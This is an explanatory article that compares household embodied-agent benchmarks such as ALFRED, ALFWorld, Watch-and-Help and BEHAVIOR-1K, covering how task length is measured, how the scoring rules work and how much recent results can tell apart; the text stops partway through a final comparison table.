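# Why household embodied-agent benchmarks have mostly tested short tasks, and what that leaves unmeasured

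## What is a household embodied-agent benchmark, and what does "horizon" mean?

An embodied agent is an AI system that perceives and acts through a real or simulated body. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (Deitke, Batra and colleagues, 2022) contrasts such agents with "passive" systems like image classifiers. An embodied agent's actions change what it sees and can do next, whereas a classifier's answer has no effect on the next image it receives.

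A household embodied-agent benchmark is a standard test that puts an agent in a simulated home, gives it a chore and scores whether it completes the chore. Four of the best known are ALFRED, ALFWorld, Watch-and-Help and BEHAVIOR-1K. ALFWorld adds a text version of ALFRED's chores. In Watch-and-Help, the agent watches someone do a chore and then helps with it. BEHAVIOR-1K is a collection of 1,000 household activities.

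Researchers disagree about whether tests like these are long or short. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) describes its tasks as long-horizon, while *WorldLines* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) says that embodied benchmarks often focus on short-horizon tasks. Both can be right, because "horizon" (how far a task stretches) has at least five measures, and a task can be long by one and short by another.

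### How a test runs

ALFRED starts each run by placing the agent and the movable objects at random points in one of 120 simulated rooms. The agent receives a goal, such as "Put a hot potato slice on the counter", along with step-by-step directions, which ALFWorld omits. The agent gets an image from its own camera and picks an action, then the simulator carries out the action and returns a new image. This repeats until the agent issues a Stop action, reaches 1,000 steps, or has more than ten failed actions, such as walking into a wall or trying to pick up a countertop.

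A program then checks the final state of the room. For the potato, full success means that a hot potato slice is on a countertop, and the main score doesn't depend on how it got there. ALFRED also gives partial credit by splitting the goal into goal conditions, each a single fact that must be true at the end. The potato chore has four: a potato is sliced, a slice is hot, a slice is on a counter, and the hot slice and the slice on the counter are the same one. An agent that cuts the potato and carries a cold slice to the counter scores two out of four.

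The simulator then discards the room, and the next run starts from a fresh one. Each run is an episode. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of language-model agents, defines an episode as one complete attempt at a task, from a set starting state to success, failure or time-out.

Throughout the episode, the agent sees only what is in front of its camera, a restriction called partial observability. If the knife is in a drawer, the agent has to open the drawer to find it. The planning software that produced ALFRED's example solutions, however, worked from a complete list of where everything was.

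For a program to check a goal, someone has to write the goal in a formal language. ALFRED and ALFWorld use PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), which describes a world as a set of facts and rules for how each action changes them. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a player standing at a closed microwave with a mug inside. The action "open microwave" replaces the fact "closed" with the fact "open" and leaves the other facts unchanged. BEHAVIOR uses its own language, BDDL (BEHAVIOR Domain Definition Language), to state each chore's starting conditions and goal as logical facts about objects.

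The agent is often one of two kinds of model. A vision-language model takes in images and text and produces text, so it can read an instruction, look at a camera frame and name the next action. A vision-language-action model is a vision-language model trained further to output robot actions directly (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026, *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*).

### Counting actions: one potato at three scales

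The most common measure of horizon is the number of actions from the start of a task to its completion. The weakness of this measure is that an "action" can be almost any size.

ALFRED's published examples include a crowd worker's directions for a version of the potato chore, which involve eleven operations. The robot walks to the table, picks up the knife and slices the potato. It walks to the counter and puts the knife down. It walks back to the table, picks up a slice, walks to the stove and heats the slice in the microwave there. Then it walks to the counter and sets the slice down.

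An ALFRED agent cannot issue those operations directly and must choose from 13 low-level actions: five for moving and looking around, seven for handling objects, and Stop. When it handles an object, it must also mark the object's pixels in the camera image. Heating the slice is one operation but takes roughly eight actions (Open, Put, Close, ToggleOn, ToggleOff, Open, Pickup, Close). Forward moves in such simulators are small (25 centimetres in PointNav, a related navigation test), so suppose each of the five walks takes eight moves and turns. The walks then take 40 actions, the heating 8, the remaining handling 5 and the Stop 1, for a total of 54.

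ALFWorld's agent types higher-level commands such as "go to" and "heat", each of which stands for several of ALFRED's small actions. ALFWorld leaves out chores that involve slicing, so its nearest equivalent uses a whole potato. The scripted expert that Shridhar and colleagues wrote for ALFWorld handles this type of chore in six stages: find the object, pick it up, find the microwave, heat the object, find the destination, and put the object there. With a "slice" command added, the full chore would take eleven commands, one for each operation in the crowd worker's directions.

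Real robots act in much smaller steps than either. Deitke and colleagues note that ALFRED's Pickup, a shortcut, succeeds whenever the agent is looking at the object and is close enough to it. Without this shortcut, a controller has to send new commands to the arm and gripper many times a second. The rate is 10 per second in *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robot arms, and 20 per second in the kitchen tasks of *RoboCasa-Mem* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which are for robots that also drive around.

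The kitchen benchmark *RoboCasa* (2024) includes a chore similar to the potato one, in which the robot picks up frozen food, puts it in a microwave and turns the microwave on. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026), which expands that benchmark, reports that most human demonstrations last between 10 and 60 seconds, with some beyond three minutes. The potato chore adds a knife and several walks, so 90 seconds is a reasonable guess for its length. At 20 commands a second, that comes to 1,800 steps.

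| What counts as one step | Example | Steps for the potato slice |
|---|---|---|
| High-level command | "heat potato slice with microwave" | 11 |
| Low-level simulator action | Open, or one short move forward | about 54 |
| Motor command, 20 per second | a small adjustment of the arm | about 1,800 |

The count rises more than 160-fold from the top row to the bottom, but the plan is the same eleven operations in the same order. At every scale the robot must hold the knife before it can cut, empty its hand before it can pick up a slice, and heat the slice before the final placement. An agent that has worked out this order at the level of commands learns nothing more about it from the other 1,789 steps.

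Finer control brings added difficulties, some of which require planning about positions and reach. For example, ALFWorld's text version lets an agent put a large pot in a small microwave, which a simulator with physics would prevent. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye et al., 2026) cites work on BEHAVIOR that found a robot can complete one skill and still fail to meet the conditions for starting the next. But a step count alone cannot show how much of this planning a task contains, and comparing step counts across benchmarks is meaningless unless the actions are of similar size.

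Step counts also depend on how well the agent performs, not only on the task. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, which covers language-model agents in general, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) distinguish the length a task requires from the length of a given run, since repeated failures can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty operations.

### Sub-goals and human time

Counting sub-goals, the stages of a task, measures its length in a way that doesn't depend on the size of each action. Heating the potato is one sub-goal whether it takes one command or several hundred. The crowd worker's directions divide the chore into eleven sub-goals, and that number would be the same for a robot that moved in half-centimetre increments.

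However, someone has to decide where one stage ends and the next begins. Larchenko and colleagues divided human demonstrations of the 100 household tasks in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition that uses BEHAVIOR-1K's activities, in two ways. They got 1,093 stages in total when they used slices of equal duration, but only 413 when they used the boundaries of skills that annotators had labelled. Sub-goal counts are therefore safest for comparing tasks within one benchmark. In RoboCasa365, for instance, most tasks need one or two sub-tasks and a few need 15 or more.

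Human time depends on how the person does the task, but not on action size or anyone's choice of boundaries. Robotics benchmarks usually report how long a person takes while steering the simulated robot by remote control. According to He and colleagues, the average demonstration in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge lasts about 352 seconds measured this way. Most people would be a good deal faster using their own hands.

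A task can also take a long time without requiring more planning. Cooking a real potato in a microwave may take several minutes, while running the microwave in ALFRED takes only two actions, ToggleOn and ToggleOff. The wait would make up most of the time a person spends on the task, but it would add no steps to the plan.

### The gap between seeing and needing

The fourth measure is the time between seeing a fact and having to use it. Cherepanov and colleagues call this the information gap, and measure it from the last moment a relevant cue is available to the start of the phase in which the robot must act on it. They report it separately from episode length because an episode also includes watching, waiting and moving. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) defines a related quantity, a policy's memory length, as the distance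 between the policy's current action and the oldest observation that action depends on.

In the potato chore the gaps are small. One occurs when the agent leaves the slices on the table, puts the knife away, and has to find its way back. This gap lasts one short round trip, and an agent that has forgotten where the table is can look around for it again. The other gap is shorter but more awkward. Shridhar and colleagues point out that the view just before an object goes into the microwave looks much like the view just after it comes out. An agent with no record of its last few actions may not be able to tell which moment it is in, and some of their early models heated an egg several times.

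Designers can make the gap much longer on purpose. In 70 of MIKASA-Robo-VLA's 90 tasks, the environment's timing fixes the gap. In 28 of those, the gap is longer than 16 frames, the widest fixed window of recent images that Cherepanov and colleagues found among the vision-language-action models they reviewed. A model that relied only on such a window would lose the cue before needing it.

### What carries over to the next task

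When the potato task ends, the knife on the counter and the spare slices on the table don't carry over to the next episode. In a real home they would still be there, and the next request might well be to put the knife away.

Some newer benchmarks test this directly. In *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026), each task comes with a record of earlier interactions that contains evidence the agent needs. Zhang and colleagues say a household assistant would have to remember the user's routines, the state of the home and past interactions over long periods.

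Carry-over has little to do with how long any single chore is. Fetching someone's preferred mug takes seconds but may depend on a conversation from last week. In their survey, Chen and colleagues make the same point about software agents, which can store a user's preferences across many brief exchanges without ever facing a long task.

### Few steps with a long gap, many steps with none

One RoboCasa-Mem task requires the robot to prepare two cups of coffee, put sugar in one and later select the sweetened cup. Once the sugar has dissolved, the robot can no longer tell from its camera images which cup contains it. The core of the task takes two or three high-level commands: add sugar to a cup, wait, pick up the same cup. If the cups stand for an hour, the robot has to remember the right one for an hour, but the number of commands stays the same. Chen and colleagues designed the task this way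 to test memory itself rather than use task length as a proxy for it.

A task can also be long without requiring memory. LIBERO-Long is a set of ten long robot-manipulation tasks, but *RMBench* (2026) excludes them from the tasks that explicitly demand memory because everything relevant stays in view throughout. A household equivalent would be moving forty plates from a table into an open dishwasher beside it. The robot would need to make forty picks and forty placements, using many thousands of motor commands, but the plates still on the table would always show what remained to be done, so it could finish without remembering the plates it had already moved.

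## How long are the tasks in ALFRED, ALFWorld and Watch-and-Help?

ALFRED stops an agent after 1,000 steps, Watch-and-Help after 250 and ALFWorld after 50. These limits are a poor guide to task length because a step covers more in some benchmarks than in others, and because a competent agent finishes ALFRED and ALFWorld tasks long before the limit.

### ALFRED: about 50 small actions

Shridhar and colleagues built ALFRED around 8,055 demonstrations of chores, each a complete solution generated by planning software. They average 50 low-level actions, and the average task has 7.5 sub-goals and 2.55 goal conditions. The potato chore has eleven sub-goals and four goal conditions, so it is longer than most, and the earlier estimate of 54 actions is probably a little low.

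When Shridhar and colleagues called these tasks long-horizon, they were comparing them with the datasets of the time, most of which tested navigation. In Room-to-Room, an agent follows a written route through a building, and in Touchdown it follows one through city streets. The agent can't move or change objects in either dataset. VirtualHome covered household chores, but its agents wrote out a whole program of actions without seeing the results through a camera as they went. Shridhar and colleagues report that ALFRED has longer action sequences, more kinds of action and more complex language than these datasets.

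Part of that extra length comes from step size. Room-to-Room's agent moves between fixed viewpoints, while ALFRED's moves across a fine grid, so the same walk takes more steps in ALFRED. Another difference, which doesn't depend on step size, is that ALFRED's agent can change the room, sometimes irreversibly. Shridhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to put a clean apple in the fridge but slices the only apple in the kitchen, after which it can no longer complete the task.

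Five people attempted 20 tasks each with a keyboard and mouse, in rooms from the unseen test set, and completed 91% of them. The best of the first models completed 4.0% of tasks in rooms they had seen during training and 0.5% in unseen rooms. Task length was only one possible cause of the models' low scores. The models also had to recognise unfamiliar objects and mark their pixels accurately, which is hard even in a one-step task.

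### What exploring and retrying cost in ALFRED

Alongside plain success, ALFRED has a path-weighted score that rewards short solutions:

path-weighted score = s × L* / max(L*, L)

Here s is the ordinary score (1 or 0 for full-task success, or the share of goal conditions met), L* is the number of actions in the demonstration, and L is the number the agent took. Suppose the demonstration took 50 actions and the agent succeeds:

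| Agent's actions | Calculation | Path-weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 / 50 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 50 / 50 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 50 / 100 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 50 / 200 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 50 / 1,000 | 0.05 |

An agent gets no extra credit for finishing in fewer actions than the demonstration. If it meets only half the goal conditions and takes 100 actions, its partial credit falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

The comparison penalizes exploration because the planning software already knew where everything was. An agent might look in three wrong cupboards before it finds the mug, spending ten actions to reach, open and close each one. If it finishes in 80 actions, it scores 0.625, even if each cupboard was a sensible place to look.

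The human participants lost much less. Their path-weighted score was 85.8% against a plain score of 91.0%, which implies that they took about 6% more actions than the planner on the tasks they completed. The step-by-step directions probably explain much of their efficiency, since someone who reads "walk to the coffee maker on the right" has little searching to do.

ALFRED's failure limit is harsher than the path weighting, because the eleventh failed action ends the run. For example, an agent might need 50 successful actions to finish a chore and retry whenever an action fails. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of failing, the agent needs about 56 attempts on average and exceeds the failure limit in roughly 3 to 4% of runs. At a 20% chance, it needs about 63 attempts on average, still far below the 1,000-step limit, but exceeds the failure limit in about two-thirds of runs.

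So for an unreliable agent, the failure limit matters far more than the step limit. Shridhar and colleagues say the two limits encourage efficiency and reliability, and a household robot shouldn't keep walking into walls. But the rule also means that an agent with a correct plan can fail an episode because it ran out of permitted failures while trying to pick up a fork. Opening many drawers, by contrast, lowers only its path-weighted score, as long as each drawer opens properly.

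### ALFWorld: about ten commands

ALFWorld, the text version of ALFRED's chores, has 3,553 training tasks, 140 test tasks in familiar rooms and 134 in unseen rooms. In the version connected to the visual simulator, when the agent types "go to fridge 1", a route-finding program plans the path on a ready-made map and issues all the moves and turns.

In an appendix, Shridhar and colleagues limit ALFWorld training episodes to 50 steps. Later papers, including Chen and Chen's *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) and *EVOKE* (2026), use the same limit for testing. ALFRED's average is also 50, but it counts the small actions in a typical solution rather than the most commands an agent may use.

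A typical solution is far shorter than that. Chen and Chen wrote a simple script that searches the likeliest places in a fixed order and then carries out the chore. It solved all 134 unseen games in an average of 9.7 commands, and 138 of the 140 games in familiar rooms in an average of 11.4. An agent as efficient as the script would have about 40 commands to spare in a typical game, so it could search many wrong places first. If a command fails, the game prints "Nothing happens" and the agent can try something else.

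ALFWorld is more demanding than ALFRED in one respect, because the agent gets no step-by-step directions and has to find the objects itself. The first agent that Shridhar and colleagues trained solved 35% of the unseen games in text, and 10% when its commands controlled the visual simulator.

### Watch-and-Help: up to 250 steps, with a partner

*Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2020) tests whether an agent can work out what someone wants and then help them. The agent, Bob, watches one demonstration in which a simulated person, Alice, completes a chore, without being told the goal. Bob and Alice then start together in a different apartment, where Alice pursues the same goal and Bob has to help her reach it quickly. The episode ends when they reach the goal or after 250 steps.

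Each goal consists of 2 to 8 predicates, which serve the same purpose as ALFRED's goal conditions. One goal is "two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table". Any plate will do, so Bob has to learn what kinds of object Alice wants and how many, rather than which particular ones.

A step in Watch-and-Help is larger than one in ALFRED and smaller than one in ALFWorld. In one step, Bob can walk up to one metre or perform one complete operation, such as grabbing a glass or opening a cabinet. Measured in sub-goals, the largest Watch-and-Help tasks are longer than ALFRED's average of 7.5. Moving one object takes at least four sub-goals (walk to it, grab it, walk to the destination, put it down), so moving eight objects takes about 32 if an agent carries them one at a time. However, two agents share the work, and much of it repeats the same four sub-goals with another object.

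Puig and colleagues measure Bob's usefulness with a speedup score, which compares how long Alice takes alone with how long the pair takes:

speedup = (steps Alice takes alone / steps they take together) − 1

If Alice needs 100 steps alone and the pair needs 80, the speedup is 0.25. If the pair needs 50, it is 1. If Bob gets in the way and the pair needs 125, it is −0.2.

A second score combines speed with success. Each step subtracts 0.004 points and reaching the goal adds 1 point, so a success after 100 steps scores 0.6. A failure loses points for all 250 steps and scores −1.

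Alice rarely needs Bob to finish a task, so success rates alone reveal little about how well he helps. On a set of 100 harder tasks, each combining two activities such as putting away groceries and washing dishes, Alice alone succeeded 95.4% of the time. With the best of the helpers that had to infer her goal, success fell to 88.6%, even though the speedup was a respectable 0.21. Puig and colleagues attribute the weaker performance on these tasks to mistakes in inferring the goal. About a third of the predicates Bob inferred were wrong, and he missed about a third of the real ones. A longer time limit would not stop Bob from putting glasses in the dishwasher when Alice wants them on the table.

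Alice's pace is a reasonable approximation of a person's. When six people controlled her on 30 of the test tasks, they took slightly fewer steps than the software did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Zhu, Kapoor and colleagues wrote in *EXCALIBUR* (2023) that most embodied benchmarks limited episodes to 250 steps or fewer. This is true of Watch-and-Help and ALFWorld. ALFRED allows 1,000 steps, but its average demonstration takes only about 50. In EXCALIBUR's own benchmark, an agent explores a house for 2,500 steps and then answers 20 questions about what it found.

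### Scores in 2025 and 2026

ALFWorld is nearly solved. Chen and Chen report that in 2025 reinforcement learning raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to 90.8%. When they ran the released agent on the 134 unseen games, it solved 91.8%, compared with 18.7% for the same model without that training. The scripted expert that comes with ALFWorld solves 90.3%.

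Later results are higher still. In *EmbodiSkill* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model solves 93.28% using a skill guide that a second model revises from records of training runs. *AttnSR* (2026) gives results for three training methods on the unseen games: AgentPRM solved 122 of 134 (91.0%), FlowTracer 127 (94.8%) and TARL 130 (97.0%).

Models without such help can still do badly. In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026), Gemma-4-26B scored 20.1% with ReAct, a common method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. It solved 23 of the 24 games that involve moving one object, but none of the 93 that involve cleaning, heating, cooling or examining something under a lamp. This sharp split looks more like one systematic mistake than a general inability to handle tasks of this length. The paper's own planning method raised the overall score to 65.7%.

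Visual versions of the chores are harder. In *EmbodiedBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) adapted 300 tasks from ALFRED to make EB-ALFRED, which gives agents high-level actions, so "find an apple" is a single step. The best model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 64.0% of the tasks, and GPT-4o completed 56.3%.

Yang and colleagues also put 50 of the longer tasks in a separate group, most of which take more than 15 of these high-level steps:

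| Model | Basic tasks | Longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 54% |
| GPT-4o mini | 34% | 0% |

All four models did worse on the longer tasks, and the weakest failed all of them. But with 50 tasks in each group, a score near 55% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so GPT-4o's ten-point drop could easily be due to chance.

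More recent models do better on a related selection of tasks. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on 20 ALFRED tasks and 20 visual ALFWorld tasks. Gemini 4 Argon completed 30 of the 40 and GPT-6 Astra completed 29, while the three models with downloadable weights each completed between 4 and 8. Four of the tasks were not completed by any model.

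Huang and colleagues allowed 120 environment steps and gave each model only eight rounds to write code controlling the agent, so a model could fail by running out of rounds as well as by planning badly. These conditions also differ from the original ALFRED rules and from EB-ALFRED's, so the difference between 75% here and 64% on EB-ALFRED does not measure a year's progress on the same test.

Researchers are still using all three benchmarks in 2026. In *AgentSpec*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) use ALFRED to compare ways of building agents. They still describe the benchmark as long-horizon, and they report a path-weighted score. *EmbodiExp* (2026) includes EB-ALFRED in tests of whether agents can reuse past experience. *Recover, Don't Just Continue* (2026) uses EB-ALFRED to check whether training on robot failures also improves ordinary planning.

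Watch-and-Help is now used mainly in variants. *MindZero* (2026) uses an online version, in which the helper has to infer the person's goal while the person is already working. It describes these household episodes as significantly longer than those in its other test, a simple grid world, so "long" is again relative to the test used for comparison.

Another variant, Communicative Watch-And-Help, gives two agents a shared goal and lets them exchange messages, so neither has to infer the goal from a demonstration. *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) uses ten episodes of it with three to five sub-goals each, and *Grounded in Imagination* (2026) uses 50 tasks. Both keep the 250-step limit. With only ten episodes, a success rate of 80% has a standard error of nearly 13 percentage points.

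### What 134 games can still distinguish

The same problem affects the top of ALFWorld's rankings. If an agent's true success rate is p and it plays n independent games, the standard error of its measured score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a 95% success rate on 134 games:

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 134) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points

A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 91.3% to 98.7%, and most of the recent scores above 90% fall within it.

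In *AttnSR*, TARL solved three more games than FlowTracer, a lead of 2.2 points. The standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points if the two results are independent. Both agents played the same games, so a game-by-game comparison can be more sensitive, but it would still give only weak evidence that TARL is better. Even if TARL solved every game that FlowTracer solved, plus three more, one of two equally good agents would lead three games to none by chance a quarter of the time. TARL's eight-game lead over AgentPRM is better evidence of a real difference, at about twice its standard error.

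Repeated runs reduce the noise that comes from the luck of a particular training run or attempt, but they don't add new games. *EVOKE* therefore runs several seeds (different random starting points) and calculates its confidence intervals by resampling whole games, keeping all the results for each game together.

The real uncertainty may be larger than the formula gives, because the games are not fully independent. ALFRED's validation set for unseen rooms covers only four rooms, and ALFWorld's unseen games appear to come from that set. An agent that misunderstands the layout of one kitchen could lose several games for the same reason.

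ALFWorld can still show that training has raised a model's success rate from 19% to 92%, or that a change has broken a working agent, but it has little room left for ranking the best agents. An agent that solves 95% of the unseen games fails about seven, so a better planner could solve at most about seven more.

### The three tests side by side

The table uses the original versions of the tests, except where it gives later scores.

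| | ALFRED | ALFWorld | Watch-and-Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | A short move, a turn or a simple hand action | A text command such as "go to" or "heat" | Up to 1 metre of walking, or one operation such as "grab" |
| Length of a solution | 50 steps on average | About 10 steps for an efficient script | Up to 250 steps, shared with a partner |
| Size of the goal | 2.55 goal conditions on average | Similar to ALFRED, without slicing | 2 to 8 predicates |
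| Step limit | 1,000 | 50 | 250 |
| Other reason for stopping early | More than 10 failed actions | None in common use | None |
| Reward for speed | Path-weighted score | None in the main score | Speedup and a cost for each step |
| First results | 0.5% in unseen rooms; people 91% | 35% in unseen rooms, in text | 88.6% with a helper and 95.4% without, on mixed activities |
| Results in 2026 | 30 of 40 for the best model on a mix of ALFRED and visual ALFWorld tasks | 91% to 97% for trained agents, in text | Mostly on variants with different rules |

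## Is BEHAVIOR-1K a short-horizon test?

BEHAVIOR-1K's activities are long in minutes and in motor commands. In the competitions that use it, a person steering the simulated robot takes about six minutes to complete an average activity and sends more than 10,000 commands. But the number of sub-goals is much closer to ALFRED's, and each run covers only one activity, after which the simulator resets the home.

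### A thousand activities that people want done

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the public to choose activities for *BEHAVIOR-1K*, whereas benchmark designers usually choose them themselves. The team collected about 2,000 activities from the how-to site WikiHow and from time-use surveys, in which people record how they spend their days. Then 1,461 people in the United States rated, on a ten-point scale, how much they would like a robot to take over these activities. Each activity received fifty ratings. Tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor were rated highest, and playing games was rated near the bottom. The benchmark consists of the 909 highest-rated activities plus 91 from its predecessor, BEHAVIOR-100.

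Length played no part in the selection, so the activities vary. They involve from 3 to 47 objects each and require 2 to 11 kinds of change, such as heating or soaking. By the same count, an ALFRED task involves two objects and two or three kinds of change. Li and colleagues left out activities that require interacting with people, because simulating people realistically is still too difficult. The robot therefore never has to ask what someone wants or work around a person using the sink.

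Lay annotators wrote each activity's starting facts and goal in BDDL. For clearing up bottles, a goal could amount to this:

for every bottle b: inside(b, bin)

This goal doesn't specify an order or route, so a robot may carry the bottles one at a time or several together. Similarly, if the starting conditions only require a bottle to be on a table, the simulator can select the table, the bottle and its exact position, so one definition can produce any number of starting arrangements.

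### What the first agents were given

Li and colleagues trained three agents by reinforcement learning on three activities: throwing empty bottles and cups into a bin (CollectTrash), putting items away in a drawer (StoreDecoration) and wiping a dirty table with a wet cloth (CleanTable). They rewarded the agents only for finishing the activity. One agent turned camera images directly into joint commands. Another chose from six ready-made operations (pick, place, push, navigate, dip and wipe), and the third chose from the same six but also received its last three observations.

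| Agent | StoreDecoration | CollectTrash | CleanTable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint commands | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ready-made operations | 48% | 42% | 77% |
| Ready-made operations and recent history | 55% | 63% | 88% |

The agent's success depended heavily on simplifications in the ready-made operations. "Pick" fixed the object rigidly to the gripper as soon as all the fingers touched it. To speed up training, the simulator also moved the robot straight to the end position of each operation if it could get there without a collision. When Li and colleagues made the robot carry out its full movements, success fell by only 2 to 6 percentage points. When they also made it grasp objects physically, success fell to 0% on all three activities, even with the same agent choosing the operations.

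The activities are not especially long when counted in these operations. CleanTable takes at least 6 and CollectTrash at least 16, while an efficient script solves an ALFWorld game in about 10 commands.

Recent history helped most on CollectTrash, where it added 21 points. A robot looking at the bin can't see which places it has already cleared, so it needs a record of where it has been. History added 11 points on CleanTable, the six-operation activity, and only 7 on StoreDecoration. The benefit of memory depends on what the robot can see when it chooses an action, as well as on how many operations the activity takes.

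### The 2025 competition

The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2025) took 50 of the 1,000 activities, including cooking, cleaning, rearranging and installing things, and removed most of the help the first agents had received. Entrants had to control a two-armed robot on wheels directly. For training, they got 200 human demonstrations of each task, or 10,000 in all. The cost of collecting these helps explain why other benchmarks keep their tasks short. The average demonstration lasts 397 seconds, or 6.6 minutes. The organisers give the total as over 1,200 hours, though 10,000 demonstrations at that average would total about 1,100.

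Each run was limited to twice the mean human time for the task, or about 13 minutes for an average task. Between runs, only the starting positions of the robot and the task-relevant objects changed. The organisers also gave the robot the task's number, so it didn't have to work out from an instruction which of the 50 chores to do.

They ranked entries by Q-score, a form of partial credit. The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* defines it as the fraction of sub-goals completed, using whichever version of the goal the robot came closest to meeting:

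Q = the largest value of (conditions met / conditions required) among the permitted versions of the goal

For example, a goal might allow three bottles to go either all in a bin or all in a recycling box. A robot that leaves two in the bin and one in the box has met two-thirds of the first option and one-third of the second, so it scores 0.67.

Eighteen teams entered, and five never completed a task. The Robot Learning Collective, an independent team, won with a Q-score of 0.260 on the hidden test and completed 12.4% of its runs, or 62 out of 500 (ten hidden starting arrangements for each of the 50 tasks). A completed run has a Q-score of 1, so the winner's failed runs averaged (0.260 − 0.124) / (1 − 0.124), or about 0.16, meaning the robot had typically done very little of the task when it failed.

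### The winning entry and stage tracking

The winners, Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, started from Pi0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. According to *BEHAVIOR Challenge 1st Place*, the team's own summary, they removed the language model and gave the robot a learned code for each of the 50 tasks, so it read no text.

Pi0.5 produces each burst of movement by starting from random noise and gradually refining it. The team's main contribution was to shape this noise to match the way the robot's joints move together in the demonstrations, which made training more efficient and the movements smoother.

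They added stage tracking because many moments in these tasks look alike, as the views before and after microwaving do in ALFRED. Their model estimated which stage of the task the robot had reached, and the software smoothed those estimates over time.

He and colleagues, whose team came second in 2026, adapted the method and describe it in detail. They cut each task's demonstrations into stages of equal duration:

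number of stages = mean demonstration length / 30 seconds, rounded up, with a minimum of 5 and a maximum of 15

A task that takes people 352 seconds is divided into 12 stages. The stage number shows roughly how far the robot has got through the task, but not what it has picked up or where it left anything. This is very little memory, though it can be enough to distinguish "about to start" from "just finished".

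He and colleagues also tested how much an accurate estimate matters by replacing it with a clock that advanced the stage number at a steady rate, whatever the robot had done. The robot completed 25.2% of runs with the clock and 26.9% with the estimate, a gain of 17 successes in 1,000 runs. Its Q-score rose from 0.480 with the clock to 0.494 with the estimate. Both versions gave the robot some information about its progress, so the comparison doesn't show how it would do without any.

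Separating tasks that look alike brought a larger gain. Seventeen of the 100 tasks in 2026 start in the same kitchen and can look alike at first. He and colleagues split the tasks into 17 groups, with no two tasks in a group starting in the same room, and trained an add-on for each group. Success rose from 21.3% to 26.9%, though some of the gain may come from the add-ons' extra training.

### Team Comet's close second

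*Openpi Comet* (Qu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the runner-up, Comet, an NVIDIA entry that also built on Pi0.5. Comet had a Q-score of 0.251 and completed 11.4% of the hidden runs, five fewer runs than the winner. Chance could easily explain that gap, and on the public test Comet completed more tasks than the winner, 14.4% against 11.2%.

Comet focused on training data. A model trained on demonstrations of a single task succeeded on only 2 of the 50 tasks, and adding more tasks to the training set steadily raised that number. The team then started the robot from slightly altered positions, let it attempt the tasks and trained it further on its own successes. Over three rounds averaging about 8,500 attempts each, the Q-score on the public test rose from 0.19 to 0.22. Comet eventually completed 22 of the 50 tasks at least once.

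The Robot Learning Collective also found that training on many tasks helped. Its single-task models never recovered from a mistake, while the model trained on all 50 learned to use skills from other tasks, for instance to pick up an item it had dropped.

### What changed in 2026

The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge doubled the tasks to 100 and the demonstrations to 20,000 (about 1,950 hours), and raised the number of houses from three to seven. The organisers cut the time limit from 2 to 1.5 times the mean human time and tested each entry on 20 hidden arrangements per task, or 2,000 runs. Teams had to submit results from a single evaluation and could not repeat runs and keep the best (BEHAVIOR Challenge, 2026).

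He and colleagues list the official results for the top six, shown here with the 2025 winner:

| Team | Q-score | Full-task success |
|---|---|---|
| The North Star | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| IF1001 (He and colleagues) | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| Cyber | 0.596 | 39.6% |
| Anyverse | 0.498 | 32.0% |
| Autolab | 0.495 | 30.9% |
| XYRobot | 0.484 | 28.9% |
| Robot Learning Collective (2025 rules) | 0.260 | 12.4% |

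The two years are not directly comparable, because half of the 2026 tasks are new and the average demonstration is shorter, at 352 seconds. However, on the original 50 tasks alone, He and colleagues report that their robot completed 38.1% of public runs, compared with 11.2% for the 2025 winner, despite a tighter time limit. The change in tasks therefore doesn't explain most of the improvement. Failed runs also got further, with an average Q-score of about 0.39 for the 2026 winner, compared with 0.16 in 2025, calculated the same way.

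The North Star, a team from Huawei that had come fourth in 2025, won by having AI agents write robot programs. According to NetEase's *踢开具身Scaling的另一扇门* (2026), a Chinese news report, these agents read the task descriptions and example demonstrations and experimented in training versions of the tasks. They then wrote programs that connected the robot's vision, planning and control. When a program failed, they used its logs and videos to repair it, sometimes with human corrections. In the test, the robot ran either a finished program or a trained vision-language-action model, depending on the task.

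With this approach, much of the planning happens before the test. The program can already contain the order of steps for a known task, along with checks and branches for things that go wrong. The Q-score measures how well the finished program works, but it can't show whether the robot could have worked out the plan when given the task for the first time.

General-purpose models can also do some of these tasks, but they need a lot of time and computation. He and colleagues cite a system in which GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot using notes prepared from the demonstrations. It completed 37% of the 100 tasks, with one attempt at each. Preparing for and running each task took over 400 minutes and 70 million tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) on average.

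### How long the tasks are by each measure

| Measure | BEHAVIOR Challenge | ALFRED or ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level steps | About 10,500 motor commands on average in 2026 | 50 small actions on average |
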